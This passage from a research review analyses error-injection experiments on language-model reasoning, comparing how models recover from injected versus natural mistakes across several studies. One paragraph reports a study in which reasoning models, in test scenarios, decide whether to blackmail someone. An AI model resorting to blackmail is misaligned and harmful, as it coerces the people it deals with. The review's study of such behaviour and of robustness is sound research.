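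The order in which kind and difficulty enter the analysis can raise or lower their shares, because the two are correlated in this sample. About half of the number and operator edits were on GSM8K, the easiest set, while most text edits were on harder sets. When Jia and Mu reran the analysis with difficulty first, the share for kind rose to 2.9 percent and the share for difficulty fell to 96.7 percent, so the order does not explain the imbalance.

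The difficulty ranking is a more serious problem. Jia and Mu used four levels, from easiest to hardest: GSM8K, MMLU, the rest of BIG-Bench Hard, and multistep arithmetic. The hardest level contained only number and operator edits, so the regression could not compare them with text edits there. As a result, it did not count the 45.9-point gap as an effect of the kind of error, and attributed the high propagation rate to difficulty instead.

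Multistep arithmetic may not belong at the top difficulty level, either. With text edits, errors propagated less often on multistep arithmetic (18.6 percent) than on MMLU (22.3 percent) or on BIG-Bench Hard as a whole (40.9 percent). When Jia and Mu put all of BIG-Bench Hard on one level, the interaction's share rose from 0.4 to 2.0 percent, but difficulty's share was still 97.1 percent.

The shares also depend on which cases make up the sample. If the calculation is repeated with only the four rates in the table, weighted equally, difficulty accounts for 64 to 69 percent of the explained deviance and kind for 21 to 26 percent, depending on which is entered first. The interaction accounts for the other 10 percent. Difficulty still has the largest share, but the effect of kind is not negligible.

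This calculation is also biased, because it relies on the one hard task where the kind of edit mattered most. On two other tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, evaluating logical expressions and counting objects, number edits propagated 3.8 and 8.0 points less often than text edits. Jia and Mu suggest that a changed number disrupts the reasoning only if the task is arithmetic, and that the model otherwise ignores it as noise. That is plausible, but it means that an edit's effect depends on whether it changes something needed to reach the answer. Classifying edits only as number or text misses this, because two edits of the same kind can differ in whether they do so.

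The variable also combines text edits with different propagation rates. On MMLU, errors propagated 31.0 percent of the time when the edit confidently asserted a wrong answer, but only 8.5 percent of the time when it contradicted a factual premise. This 22.5-point gap is larger than the 18.6-point overall gap between MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

Finally, the 98.8 percent is a share of only the deviance that the regression explains. Judging from the propagation rates in the sample, kind and difficulty together explain only about 11 percent of the total deviance. Whether a particular error propagates therefore depends mostly on other factors, such as the individual problem or the wording of the step.

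Even the direction of the difficulty effect varies across studies. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, seven models continued from edited openings of their own solutions to GSM8K problems and to the harder MATH problems. All seven kept a larger share of their normal accuracy on MATH than on GSM8K. Gemma 2 27B, for example, kept 44 percent of its normal accuracy on MATH (25.4 percent, down from 57.8) and 13 percent on GSM8K (12.1 percent, down from 90.8).

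The length of the openings might explain this. Each was 100 tokens long, which is a good part of a GSM8K solution but only the beginning of many MATH solutions. An error that early in a MATH solution may have concerned a detail that the rest of the solution didn't need, or left the model more room to correct it. Unlike Jia and Mu, the experimenters also didn't restrict the test to problems the models had solved. So the result doesn't refute the claim that harder tasks make errors more likely to propagate, but it shows that a different procedure can reverse the pattern.

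So where an error occurs matters at least as much to the argument about realism as its type. Testing a model with even a fully realistic error in an easy problem may reveal little about how it handles the same error in a problem near the limit of its ability.

### Why edit size mattered in one study and not in another

With Gemma-2-9B, Jia and Mu also varied how much they changed the numbers, and found that this had almost no effect. The table shows how often the errors propagated.

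| Original number n becomes | GSM8K (%) | Multistep arithmetic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| n + 1 | 6.1 | 68.1 |
| 2n | 5.9 | 66.4 |
| 2n + 3 | 8.6 | 64.5 |

Yee and colleagues found that recovery on GSM8K rose by 19 to 48 points when they used a large error instead of a small one. The two results can be reconciled because the studies tested different ranges. If the original number is 4, Jia and Mu's largest change gives 11, while Yee and colleagues' addition of 101 gives 105. A child in a word problem could have 11 apples, but 105 would look odd. Recovery may stay flat while the number is believable and rise only once it becomes absurd. Neither study tested enough error sizes on the same chains to test this explanation.

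Larger changes also had little room to raise recovery on GSM8K, because Gemma already recovered from about 94 percent of the smallest ones. In the study by Yee and colleagues, Llama 3 70B recovered from only 32 percent of errors of 1. The rate may be lower partly because they removed edits that could not affect the answer, which would count as recoveries whatever their size. Jia and Mu describe no such check.

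This cannot explain the flat result on multistep arithmetic, where Gemma recovered only about a third of the time. But the numbers in those problems don't stand for real things like apples or dollars, so an intermediate value of 105 is no stranger than one of 11. The model may have to redo the calculation to find an error of any size. One could test this guess by giving the model the same calculation once as a bare expression and once as a story problem.

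Gemma-2-9B is also much smaller than Llama 3 70B, and small models may be less sensitive to implausible numbers. Until someone tests the same models on both ranges, the safest reading is that an error's size matters when it makes the number conspicuous. If so, the exact size may matter little to an experimenter who wants realistic errors, as long as it stays within a believable range, but an error of 101 would probably make the model look more robust than it is.

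### One model, two very different results

Two studies tested Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. In Jia and Mu's study, 12.4 percent of the errors propagated. In Aravindan and Kejriwal's, wrong arithmetic lowered accuracy by 35 points.

The two figures measure different things, but they still differ when both are converted to the share of wrong answers after an injected error. Llama gave a wrong answer in 12.4 percent of Jia and Mu's continuations and 39 percent of Aravindan and Kejriwal's. In the second study, it also answered 4 percent wrong without an injected error, which explains only a small part of the difference.

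| | Jia and Mu | Aravindan and Kejriwal |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Only those Llama had solved itself (its accuracy was 55.3%) | 100 problems, of which Llama finished 96 correctly from an unedited partial solution |
| Text edited | Llama's own chain | The solution supplied with GSM8K |
| Edit | A changed number or a swapped operator | A false result for an equation |
| How Llama received it | As its own unfinished answer | As a "partial solution" to complete |
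| Wrong answers after an error | 12.4% | 39% |

The choice of problems probably explains some of the gap. Llama solved only a little over half of the GSM8K problems in Jia and Mu's runs, and those were presumably the easier ones. If difficulty matters as much as they argue, dropping the unsolved problems should lower the propagation rate.

The studies also used different edits. Aravindan and Kejriwal always replaced a correct result with a wrong one. Jia and Mu mostly swapped operators in their GSM8K runs with Gemma, and these swaps did less harm than number changes. They used both kinds of edit on Llama too, and if most were operator swaps, that could have lowered Llama's propagation rate as well.

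It is less clear whether it matters who wrote the chain. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* compared edited versions of openings written by the tested model and by another model. For the five models without special reasoning training, accuracy on GSM8K differed by at most about four points. The difference was large for QwQ 32B Preview, which, unlike Llama 3.1 8B, is a reasoning model. However, the solutions supplied with GSM8K may be a special case because people wrote them and kept them short. A short solution gives a model fewer places to find the correct value again.

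Llama recovered less often when the error was in a partial solution handed to it, which is the opposite of what *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) would suggest. That paper places the same error either in the model's own answer or in the user's message. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) summarizes the results as showing that models often correct an error that comes from someone else but miss the identical error in their own output. Either the other differences outweighed the effect of how the text reached Llama, or the label "partial solution" led Llama to accept the text.

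A comparison within one model family shows an even larger gap. Gemma-2-9B answered correctly after 96 percent of Jia and Mu's edits on GSM8K. The larger Gemma 2 27B got only 12.1 percent of GSM8K problems right after a language model edited the opening of Gemma's solution. Both models were continuing their own text, so authorship cannot explain the gap. The second experiment allowed edits that change the meaning of a phrase as well as its numbers, and its accuracy figure includes the 9 percent of problems that the model failed without an edit.

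These gaps are as large as most of the effects of error type or size within a single study, so a recovery rate is hard to interpret without knowing the procedure used to measure it. To separate the effect of who wrote the reasoning from the effect of how it is presented to Llama, an experimenter could put the same wrong result into Llama's own chain and into the supplied solution. Each would then be presented both as Llama's unfinished answer and as someone else's work, with all four versions run on the same problems.

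## Does a model treat an injected error as it treats its own?

The argument for realistic edits works only if injected errors share every property of natural errors that affects recovery. One way to test this is to take reasoning chains with each kind of error, cut them right after the mistake, and compare how the model continues. Wu and colleagues ran such a test and found that models handled the two kinds very differently, even though the injected errors were often exact copies of natural ones.

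### A test with nearly exact copies

Wu and colleagues wanted to teach small models to correct themselves without reinforcement learning, which is expensive. They adapted a method from self-driving cars. A driving model trained only on correct driving drifted until it straddled the edge of its lane, because it had little guidance on how to get back. Its developers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the model to steer back. The equivalent for reasoning is to insert a wrong step into a correct chain, follow it with the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake", and then give the correct step.

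They used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, gemma-3 and Llama-3.2 families. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving Sudoku puzzles on a four-by-four grid. For each model and task, they trained two versions:

- The clean version learned only from correct chains.
- The error-trained version learned from a mixture in which 20 percent of the chains contained one to four injected errors, each followed by the announcement and the correction. The training did not teach the model to write the wrong steps themselves.

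To design the errors, they first trained clean versions and examined the mistakes those versions made. For multiplication, this led to the wrong carries and changed digits described earlier. In Sudoku, half of the injected errors were invalid moves, such as repeating a number in a row. The other half filled in a cell when more than one number was still possible.

They then measured how closely the multiplication errors matched the natural ones. They collected 100 chains in which a clean model had miscalculated, cut each chain just before the mistake, and had their program generate 10,000 wrong versions of the next step. These included the model's exact error in 95.3 percent of cases for Qwen2.5, 99.0 percent for gemma-3 and 96.0 percent for Llama-3.2. For 70 percent of Qwen2.5's errors, more than 15 percent of the generated versions matched exactly.

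For the main test, they cut chains right after the first error, natural or injected, and had the error-trained version of the model continue them. They counted an error as recognized if the model flagged a mistake in the next step, and as corrected if the step after that was also right.

| Task and model | Measure | Injected errors (%) | Natural errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5 | Recognized | 94 | 8 |
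| Multiplication, gemma-3 | Recognized | 83 | 20 |
| Multiplication, Qwen2.5 | Recognized | 100 | 78 |
| Multiplication, Qwen2.5 | Corrected | 99 | 40 |

Qwen2.5's correction rates for injected and natural multiplication errors differed by 59 percentage points. Sampling words at random instead of always choosing the most probable one made little difference to the correction rates.

In multiplication, the appearance of the errors is unlikely to explain the gap, because the program could reproduce nearly all of the natural ones exactly. The steps before the error were also correct in both cases. The main remaining difference is that the program placed errors at random steps, while the natural ones occurred at steps the model had failed to calculate.

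Wu and colleagues report no such match for Sudoku, so the natural errors there may have been a different mixture of the two kinds. But that alone cannot explain the result. Qwen2.5 recognized 94 percent of an even mixture, so it must have recognized at least about 88 percent of each kind. Even if all its natural errors had been of the harder kind, it should have recognized at least about 88 percent of them, but it recognized only 8 percent.

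### Why natural errors are harder to repair

To repair a wrong step, a model usually has to redo the calculation. This is easy at a random step, because a good model gets most steps right. The clean version of Qwen2.5 solved 92 percent of the multiplication problems, each of which takes four multiplications and three additions. If these seven steps were equally hard and errors were independent, the success rate per step would be the seventh root of 0.92, or about 98.8 percent. The error-trained version corrected injected errors at almost exactly that rate.

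A natural error marks a step where the calculation has already failed once, so a second attempt is more likely to fail as well. Let q be the probability that the model gets a given step right on a fresh attempt. It varies from step to step, with mean μ and variance σ². Suppose that a repair succeeds whenever a fresh attempt would. The recovery rate for errors at random steps is then μ. Natural errors occur at each step in proportion to 1 − q, so their recovery rate is

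E[q(1 − q)] / E[1 − q] = μ − σ² / (1 − μ).

The two rates are equal only if all steps are equally hard for the model. At the other extreme, if the model always gets some steps right and always gets the others wrong, it never recovers from a natural error. Qwen2.5's 40 percent lies between these extremes.

The continuations support this explanation, since the models often announced a mistake and then wrote the same wrong step again. How often this happened is less clear, because Wu and colleagues give conflicting accounts. They say that Qwen2.5 repeated the original error in 25 percent of its failed corrections, but also that models which recognized an error without correcting it almost always repeated it. Such cases made up about 63 percent of Qwen2.5's failures (38 of 60 percentage points).

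Failed calculations explain the Sudoku result less well. Wu and colleagues added Sudoku because checking a move is much easier than finding one, yet Qwen2.5's recognition rate fell furthest on this task. The error-trained models may have learned to flag steps they would not have written themselves. That cue would work for many injected errors but fail for natural ones, which were probable enough for the model to write. The experiment did not test this explanation, but one could check whether the models miss injected errors more often when they assign those errors a higher probability.

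The gap may be a different size in ordinary experiments. The tested version had been trained on injected errors, which gave it an advantage with them, and the clean version could not correct errors at all. Larger models may also be able to do a calculation in several ways, so a second attempt would be less likely to fail in the same way as the first.

The gap may also be larger than it looks, because the natural errors came from the clean version, not from the error-trained version that had to correct them. The two share a base model and a task, but the error-trained version might have calculated some of those steps correctly. If so, it would correct fewer than 40 percent of its own errors.

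Despite these limits, the experiment shows that matching natural errors digit for digit does not guarantee a similar recovery rate. Of the five kinds of resemblance, an error's place in the reasoning seems to matter most here, and picking steps at random does not control for it.

### The same error in the user's message and in the model's answer

A model might also treat an error differently depending on whether the text appears to be its own. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Ken Tsui tested this by placing the same error either at the start of the model's answer or in the user's message. If a model corrects the error only in the user's message, lack of knowledge cannot explain why it fails to correct it in its own answer. The table shows the average accuracy of 14 open models without special reasoning training.

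| Source of the errors | Cases | Error in the model's answer (%) | Error in the user's message (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 = 3 | 286 | 49.9 | 91.0 |
| GSM8K solutions with an error written by GPT-4.1 | 1,313 | 18.3 | 88.1 |
| Solutions with a genuine error by another language model | 448 | 20.0 | 62.0 |

Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and measures it as

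1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A blind spot of 100 percent means that the model never recovers when the error is in its own answer but sometimes does when the error comes from the user. The average blind spot was 64.5 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4, which still allowed prefilled answers, it was 41.4 percent.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. R1-Distill-Llama-70B recovered from 91.6 percent of the GSM8K errors in its own answer and 88.9 percent of those in the user's message. Tsui attributes this to training data. In several common data sets for ordinary chat models, the typical example contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two data sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

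Adding "Wait" after the error raised the ordinary models' accuracy on the GSM8K errors from 18.3 to 79.6 percent. Reasoning models gain much less, presumably because they already write such words. When von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" after a wrong step in logic problems, the share of problems their models solved in most continuations rose by less than one percentage point.

Where the experimenter puts the error matters a lot for ordinary models. A prefilled answer is the right place for studying natural errors, because those also occur in the model's own answer. Presenting the faulty chain as the user's work could greatly overstate recovery. However, Tsui points out that the experiment varied only the role in the conversation, so it does not show that a model can tell text it wrote from text that someone else put into its answer.

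Von Recum and colleagues provide some evidence on whether it matters which model wrote the reasoning. They cut reasoning chains 30 percent of the way through, disrupted them, and had either the model that wrote the chain or another reasoning model continue. The table gives the share of problems for which at least five of eight continuations reached a correct answer.

| Model that continued the chain | Chain by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (%) | Chain by R1-Distill-Llama-8B (%) | Chain by QwQ-32B (%) |
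|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1 | 98.4 | 99.3 |

Performance depended far more on which model continued the chain than on which model had started it. No model scored more than about three points higher or lower with another model's chain than with its own. All three models write in a similar style, so a chain in a more different style might have had a larger effect.

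Tsui also tested natural errors, some of them from ProcessBench, a collection of math solutions by language models in which experts have marked the first wrong step. For each model, Tsui selected errors that the model itself had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. The table compares the results with those for the injected GSM8K errors that were also in the user's message.

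| Errors in the user's message | Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected into GSM8K solutions | 89.5 | 65.2 |
| The model's own, all of ProcessBench | 6.4 | 9.9 |
| The model's own, without the two Olympiad-level problem sets | 12.5 | 12.4 |

Qwen2.5-7B reached the correct answer after nine in ten injected errors but after only about one in eight of its own, even when the hardest problems were excluded. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the natural errors all come from solutions that the model failed to correct, and many are on harder problems. But some of this imbalance is inherent in natural errors, which are more common on problems the model cannot solve. Tsui therefore warns that the 64.5 percent figure results from the controlled design and does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary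 use.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B add to the disagreement described in the previous section. The model reached the correct answer only 1.9 percent of the time in Tsui's tests, which put the injected GSM8K errors in its answer, but about 88 percent of the time after Jia and Mu edited its own GSM8K reasoning chains. Both studies put the error in the model's turn rather than the user's, so the difference can't be explained by whose turn contained the error.

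The choice of errors may explain much of the difference. Tsui told GPT-4.1 to introduce a mistake and arrive at a wrong answer, then had another model confirm that the faulty reasoning led to a wrong answer. The wrong value may therefore have spread through several steps before Llama took over. Jia and Mu cut the chain at the edited step and used only problems that Llama had solved. They don't describe a similar check.

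### What models' own mistakes look like

Yee and colleagues offer evidence that injected errors resemble natural ones. In the sample described in the previous section, 7 of the 74 usable GPT-4 chains (9 percent) contained a calculation error like those they injected. In another 6 (8 percent), GPT-4 tried to skip intermediate steps, a behavior they compare to unfaithful recovery.

The sample is too small to show how common these calculation errors are, since 7 out of 74 is compatible with a true share of about 5 to 18 percent. More importantly, Yee and colleagues did not measure how often GPT-4 recovers from natural errors. Their finding is only about the category of the error, so it does not conflict with Wu and colleagues' result that models can handle two identical-looking errors differently.

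Larger collections confirm that miscalculations are only one kind of natural error, and often not the main one. For *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first wrong step in science and logic solutions by 15 language models. Only 8.8 percent of these errors were computational, while 65.1 percent were logical, meaning that a conclusion did not follow from the available information. Computational errors made up 46.5 percent of the errors in chemistry, 18.4 percent in physics and none in deductive logic.

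Miscalculations may also make up a small share of errors in advanced mathematics. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) classifies 94 failed proofs that GPT-5.5 wrote at a high reasoning setting. In 43.6 percent, the model had misread the problem or pursued the wrong objective. Changing one number in a correct proof cannot imitate these errors. Another 27.7 percent were reasoning errors, which include miscalculations, circular arguments, false claims and unjustified leaps.

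Researchers can study natural errors with an existing dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, on which two models' scores appeared earlier. It collects chains that a language model wrote for five kinds of reasoning task. Von Recum and colleagues tested newer models on it, including OpenAI's o3 and its open model gpt-oss-120b. The table shows how often each model located the first error.

| Task | GPT-4 (%) | gpt-oss-120b (%) | o3 (%) |
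|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 90.7 | 91.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 78.3 | 82.7 |
| Matching brackets | 17.1 | 73.5 | 88.7 |
| Sorting words | 35.0 | 50.7 | 64.3 |

Reasoning models have come close to the top of the scale on arithmetic and object tracking, while word sorting remains difficult for all three.

ProcessBench uses a score called F1, which combines the share of faulty solutions in which the model finds the first error (a) and the share of correct solutions that it accepts (b):

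F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A model that flags everything or accepts everything scores zero. *GPRM* (2026) lists average scores of 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini, 61.9 for GPT-4o, 58.0 for Llama 3.3 70B and 45.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-72B. All four models date from 2024, and later ones probably score higher.

Natural errors were also much harder to find in difficult problems. Llama 3.3 70B found the first error in 72.5 percent of faulty GSM8K solutions but in only 28.2 percent of those from Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. It accepted more than 90 percent of the correct solutions in both sets, so it mostly overlooked the errors in the harder set.

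The collections can also supply prefixes for testing whether a model recovers from an error, which is different from finding one on request. ProcessBench contains 172 uncorrected errors by Qwen2.5-7B, according to Tsui's count, and 64 of them are on GSM8K and MATH problems. Zhang and colleagues designed their realistic edits for this same model. Researchers could compare those edits with the model's natural errors, then cut off each faulty solution after its first error and measure how often the model recovers. This would underestimate recovery, because errors that the model had corrected the first time would be missing.

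### How an edit changes behavior apart from the error

An edit may affect a model for reasons unrelated to the error. When Yee and colleagues replaced ten random characters before the injected error, every model recovered more often on every problem set, as the table shows.

| Problem set | GPT-4, without → with noise (%) | Claude 3 Opus, without → with noise (%) | Llama 3 70B, without → with noise (%) |
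|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 77.7 → 87.5 | 69.2 → 100.0 | 55.4 → 60.6 |
| ASDiv | 74.3 → 87.2 | 70.1 → 99.5 | 70.4 → 77.9 |
| SVAMP | 76.5 → 88.9 | 62.5 → 98.5 | 73.3 → 81.9 |
| GSM8K | 78.6 → 83.5 | 69.5 → 98.6 | 42.2 → 52.3 |

Adding ten typing errors raised Claude's recovery rate on GSM8K by 29 points, while increasing the injected error from 1 to 101 raised it by 22. Asking the models to look out for mistakes had less effect, and Llama's recovery rate fell on two of the four datasets. Yee and colleagues think the typing errors led the models to expect more mistakes. If so, any edit that makes a chain of reasoning look damaged could raise the recovery rate, and the experimenter would overestimate how well the model handles errors in its own clean text.

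Von Recum and colleagues found an edit with the opposite effect. They started from 600 competition math problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems that all nine of their reasoning models had solved. They cut each model's own chain at five points, from 10 to 90 percent of its length, and applied seven kinds of disruption:

- **Harmless:** a correct next step by another model, or a paraphrase of the whole chain up to the cut.
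- **Noise:** random characters inserted into the last step, or a paragraph from Wikipedia.
- **Misleading:** a wrong next step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of a chain on another topic.

The experiment produced about 2.9 million continuations. The models usually recovered, although the smallest one did worse. On the math problems, the paraphrase lowered accuracy most consistently.

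To find out why, von Recum and colleagues used a classifier to count sentences that express doubt about the earlier reasoning, such as "Wait, is that correct?" In undisturbed chains, 15.3 percent of sentences expressed doubt. Most disruptions raised this share for a few sentences. After a paraphrase, the share was only 7.6 percent, close to the 6.8 percent in the paraphrased text itself. The paraphrasing model had apparently removed many expressions of doubt, and the tested models continued in the same confident style.

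When the paraphrase covered only the first tenth of the chain, four out of five models wrote chains about 60 percent shorter than before. But averaged over all cut points, two of the nine models wrote much longer chains after a paraphrase, so shorter reasoning cannot fully explain the lower accuracy.

Some paraphrases may have lost details from the originals, which could account for some of the failures. GPT-5.1 compared 100 paraphrases from each subject with the originals and rated 93 percent of the math, 98 percent of the science and 92 percent of the logic paraphrases as equivalent. A numeric slip also changes far less text than a paraphrase, so it may not affect the style of the continuation. The result mainly shows that rewording a correct prefix can make the reasoning that follows worse.

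Even a sentence that the model wrote itself can have an unnatural effect if it comes from a different context. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied scenarios in which reasoning models decide whether to blackmail someone or expose wrongdoing. They inserted sentences that might discourage either action, such as by expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns. These sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's reasoning in other runs. They compared them with on-policy sentences, which the model generated from the exact text before the insertion.

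In the blackmail scenario, 27.6 percent of the same model's sentences from other runs had no visible effect on the surrounding text, compared with 24.5 percent of the handwritten sentences and 11.4 percent of the on-policy ones. The on-policy sentences also changed the final decision more than the other three kinds, which barely changed it. In some cases, the on-policy sentences eliminated the blackmail.

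This suggests that a sentence's fit with its context matters more than whether the model wrote it. The sentences were not calculation errors, and the on-policy ones may have differed in content as well as fit, so the effect sizes may not carry over to arithmetic. But if models also tend to ignore injected errors that don't fit, recovery rates will be too high.

### A harmless edit of the same size

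An edit can therefore raise or lower accuracy before its error plays any part. The clean-prefix control cannot reveal this, because its text contains no edit. Let A₀ be the accuracy from the unedited prefix, Aₕ the accuracy after a harmless edit, and Aₑ the accuracy after an injected error. The total drop then has two parts:

A₀ − Aₑ = (A₀ − Aₕ) + (Aₕ − Aₑ).

The difference A₀ − Aₕ is the effect of editing the text at all, and Aₕ − Aₑ is the effect of the error. If A₀, Aₕ and Aₑ are 98, 95 and 80 percent, editing accounts for 3 points of the drop and the error for 15.

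The split is only meaningful if the harmless edit matches the injected error in everything except correctness. It should change about as many characters, at the same step, and come from the same source. If a language model writes the errors, the same model should write the harmless edits. In the cookie problem, the harmless edit for a numeric slip could change 12 × 8 = 96 to 8 × 12 = 96. For an operator swap in 120 ÷ 4 = 30, it could replace ÷ with a slash.

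Von Recum and colleagues nearly make this comparison, because the same model wrote both the correct and the wrong next steps. The table shows how much longer or shorter the chains became after each kind of step, for five of the nine models.

| Tested model | Change in length after a correct step (%) | Change in length after a wrong step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | +8.0 | +16.4 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | +5.7 | +9.0 |
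| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +5.0 | +13.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +4.6 | +20.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −0.3 | +8.8 |

QwQ-32B wrote 16.4 percent more text after a wrong step was inserted, but inserting a correct step written by another model produced about half of that increase. In one example, a model other than QwQ-32B responded to a correct step with "Wait" and confirmed the step before moving on. An experimenter who didn't also test correct steps would attribute all of the extra text to the error.

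Adding a harmless edit to a correct prefix may not reveal whether the edit makes the model more likely to look for errors, as the noise in Yee and colleagues' experiment may have done. Accuracy may not change because the prefix has no error to catch. To detect this effect, the experimenter can add a harmless edit elsewhere in a prefix that already contains an injected error and measure whether the model recovers more often.

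These controls still don't compare an injected error with a natural one. An experimenter could do so by adapting the resampling method of Macar and colleagues. The experimenter would cut a correct chain just before a step, have the model write that step repeatedly until it makes a mistake, then inject a different mistake at the same step and compare the continuations. The problem, the earlier text and the position of the error would be identical, so any difference in recovery would have to come from the wrong step itself. If the model fails at a step once in 50 attempts, finding a natural error there would take 50 samples on average, and the comparison is impossible at steps where the model never fails.

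## Early and late errors: why studies disagree

Studies disagree about whether early or late errors do more harm. Zhang and colleagues tested what they call the "cascading failure" hypothesis, that early errors are more harmful because more steps build on them. When they injected errors, late ones led to a wrong answer more often. Jia and Mu later found that early errors propagate more, and von Recum and colleagues also found early disruptions more harmful. Part of the disagreement comes from whether the experimenter edits the last step of the chain.

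### The results for Qwen2.5-7B

Zhang and colleagues injected numerical errors into four-step reasoning chains and swapped operators in two- and three-step chains. They compared the model's accuracy after these changes with its ordinary accuracy on problems of the same length.

| Edited step | Edit | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy after the edit (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | Numeric slip | 95.75 | 81.11 | 14.64 |
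| 3 of 4 | Numeric slip | 95.75 | 66.19 | 29.56 |
| 4 of 4 | Numeric slip | 95.75 | 44.06 | 51.69 |
| 2 of 2 | Operator swap | 98.85 | 54.88 | 43.97 |
| 2 of 3 | Operator swap | 96.19 | 78.28 | 17.91 |
| 3 of 3 | Operator swap | 96.19 | 39.41 | 56.78 |

They call this pattern late-stage fragility and explain it by "semantic commitment". They argue that early in a chain the model can still continue in many ways, so a wrong step may prompt it to reconsider. As the chain grows, fewer continuations are likely, and the model becomes committed to the text so far. This is their interpretation of the accuracy figures, and the experiment did not vary commitment separately from position.

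The table has no edits at step 1, and the earliest error in a four-step chain is at its midpoint. It therefore provides little evidence about opening mistakes, which are the main concern of the cascading hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues also write that operator swaps amplify the trend, but the table has no chain length with both kinds of edit, so the difference between 51.69 and 56.78 points could come from the problems rather than the type of edit.

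### The last step contains the answer

Unlike the earlier steps, the last step of a solution to a word problem gives the final answer, and this difference is separate from commitment. In the chain that Zhang and colleagues print for the problem about Natalia's clips, the last step adds 48 and 24 to get 72, then repeats 72 in the box that marks the final answer. If an experimenter changes only the 72, both times it appears, the model receives a finished solution with a wrong answer and can recover only by reopening it. After an error in step 2, the model can return to the correct value while it works through the remaining steps.

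Their example of the effect has the same feature. When the error is in the last step of the baker problem (90 + 30 = 115), the next sentence gives the total as 115 and the solution ends. When the error is in the first step (120 ÷ 4 = 25), the model continues to a second step, where it detects the mistake.

The operator swaps at step 2 help separate the two explanations. The swap caused a drop of 43.97 points when step 2 was the last step, but only 17.91 when a third step followed. In both cases the model had one correct step behind it. If commitment grew with the number of steps already written, the two drops should be similar. The large difference suggests that whether the solution is finished matters more than how many steps came before.

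The two-step and three-step chains come from different problems, which confounds the comparison. Difficulty probably does not explain the larger drop, because the two-step problems were slightly easier for the model, which should have made recovery more likely. But the swapped operators may have differed between the two sets. Swapping a final multiplication gives a very different wrong value from swapping a final subtraction, and the size of an error can affect recovery.

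Zhang and colleagues could reply that commitment depends on how much of the solution is complete, not on the number of steps. Their formulas for the position weight in their correction system differ on exactly this point. In an earlier version of the paper, titled *ASCoT* after the system, the weight of step k in a chain of K steps is

I(k) = w · e^(α·k/K),

where w and α are fitted constants. The last step then has the same weight in every chain, however long. In the appendix to the later version, the exponent is α(k − 1), which gives step 2 the same weight in every chain, whether or not it is the last. The two results for step 2 fit the earlier formula and contradict the later one. However, a weight that depends on k/K cannot distinguish growing commitment from a special effect of the last step, since both make the end of the chain the most dangerous place.

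### Evidence that a stated answer matters

*The Last Word Often Wins* varied the reasoning and the stated answer separately. It gave models with 3 and 8 billion parameters chains in which the reasoning was either correct or corrupted and the answer line was either right or wrong.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Accuracy, 3 billion (%) | Accuracy, 8 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right | 100 | 100 |
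| Corrupted | Right | 95 | 98.7 |
| Correct | Wrong | 40 | 35.3 |

Corrupting the reasoning lowered accuracy by at most 5 points, while a wrong answer line after correct reasoning lowered it by at least 60. Corrupting the end of the chain did the most harm on GSM8K, where chains ended with the answer, but corrupting the beginning did the most harm on another problem set, where they did not. The different problems in the two sets may also contribute to this reversal, but it is what we would expect if the stated answer causes late-stage fragility.

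Jia and Mu found a similar effect in the middle of chains. They edited GSM8K solutions a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, inserting sentences that confidently asserted a wrong number as the answer. In 97.7 percent of cases, Llama-3.1-8B wrote nothing afterwards, as if the solution were complete, so a stated answer can end the reasoning long before the last step. Gemma-2-9B usually went on to the correct answer after the same kind of edit, so the effect varies a lot between models.

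Reasoning models can also have trouble reopening a finished solution. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, altered digits in the results at the end of calculations and showed the chain to a model as its "previous thought". In one case, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the correct last addition in a long multiplication,

159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082,

but then gave the sum as 159,973,389,714,262, copying the altered digit. The correct sum has 388 where the copied number has 389.

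On their measure, R1 was fully misled on word problems. When they began its reply with a statement that the earlier thinking, especially the final result, was incorrect, it resisted completely. This fits the idea that the model can solve the problem but does not reconsider it unless prompted. But the test used only six word problems, and OpenAI's o3-mini resisted the altered results without such a statement. The researchers also showed the models the chain as earlier work instead of having them continue it, so their procedure differs from Zhang and colleagues'.

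Qwen2.5-7B still gave the right answer after 44 percent of the numeric slips in the last step, which none of this explains. It may have reconsidered the solution in all of those cases, or it may sometimes have copied a correct answer that the edit left in place. Zhang and colleagues say only that the edit altered a numerical value in the step. If their program changed the 48 in "48 + 24 = 72", the model could still copy the 72. If it changed the 72, the model could still copy the answer from elsewhere in the step if it appeared there again. The last-step results therefore depend on which number changed and on how much of the step stayed in the prefix.

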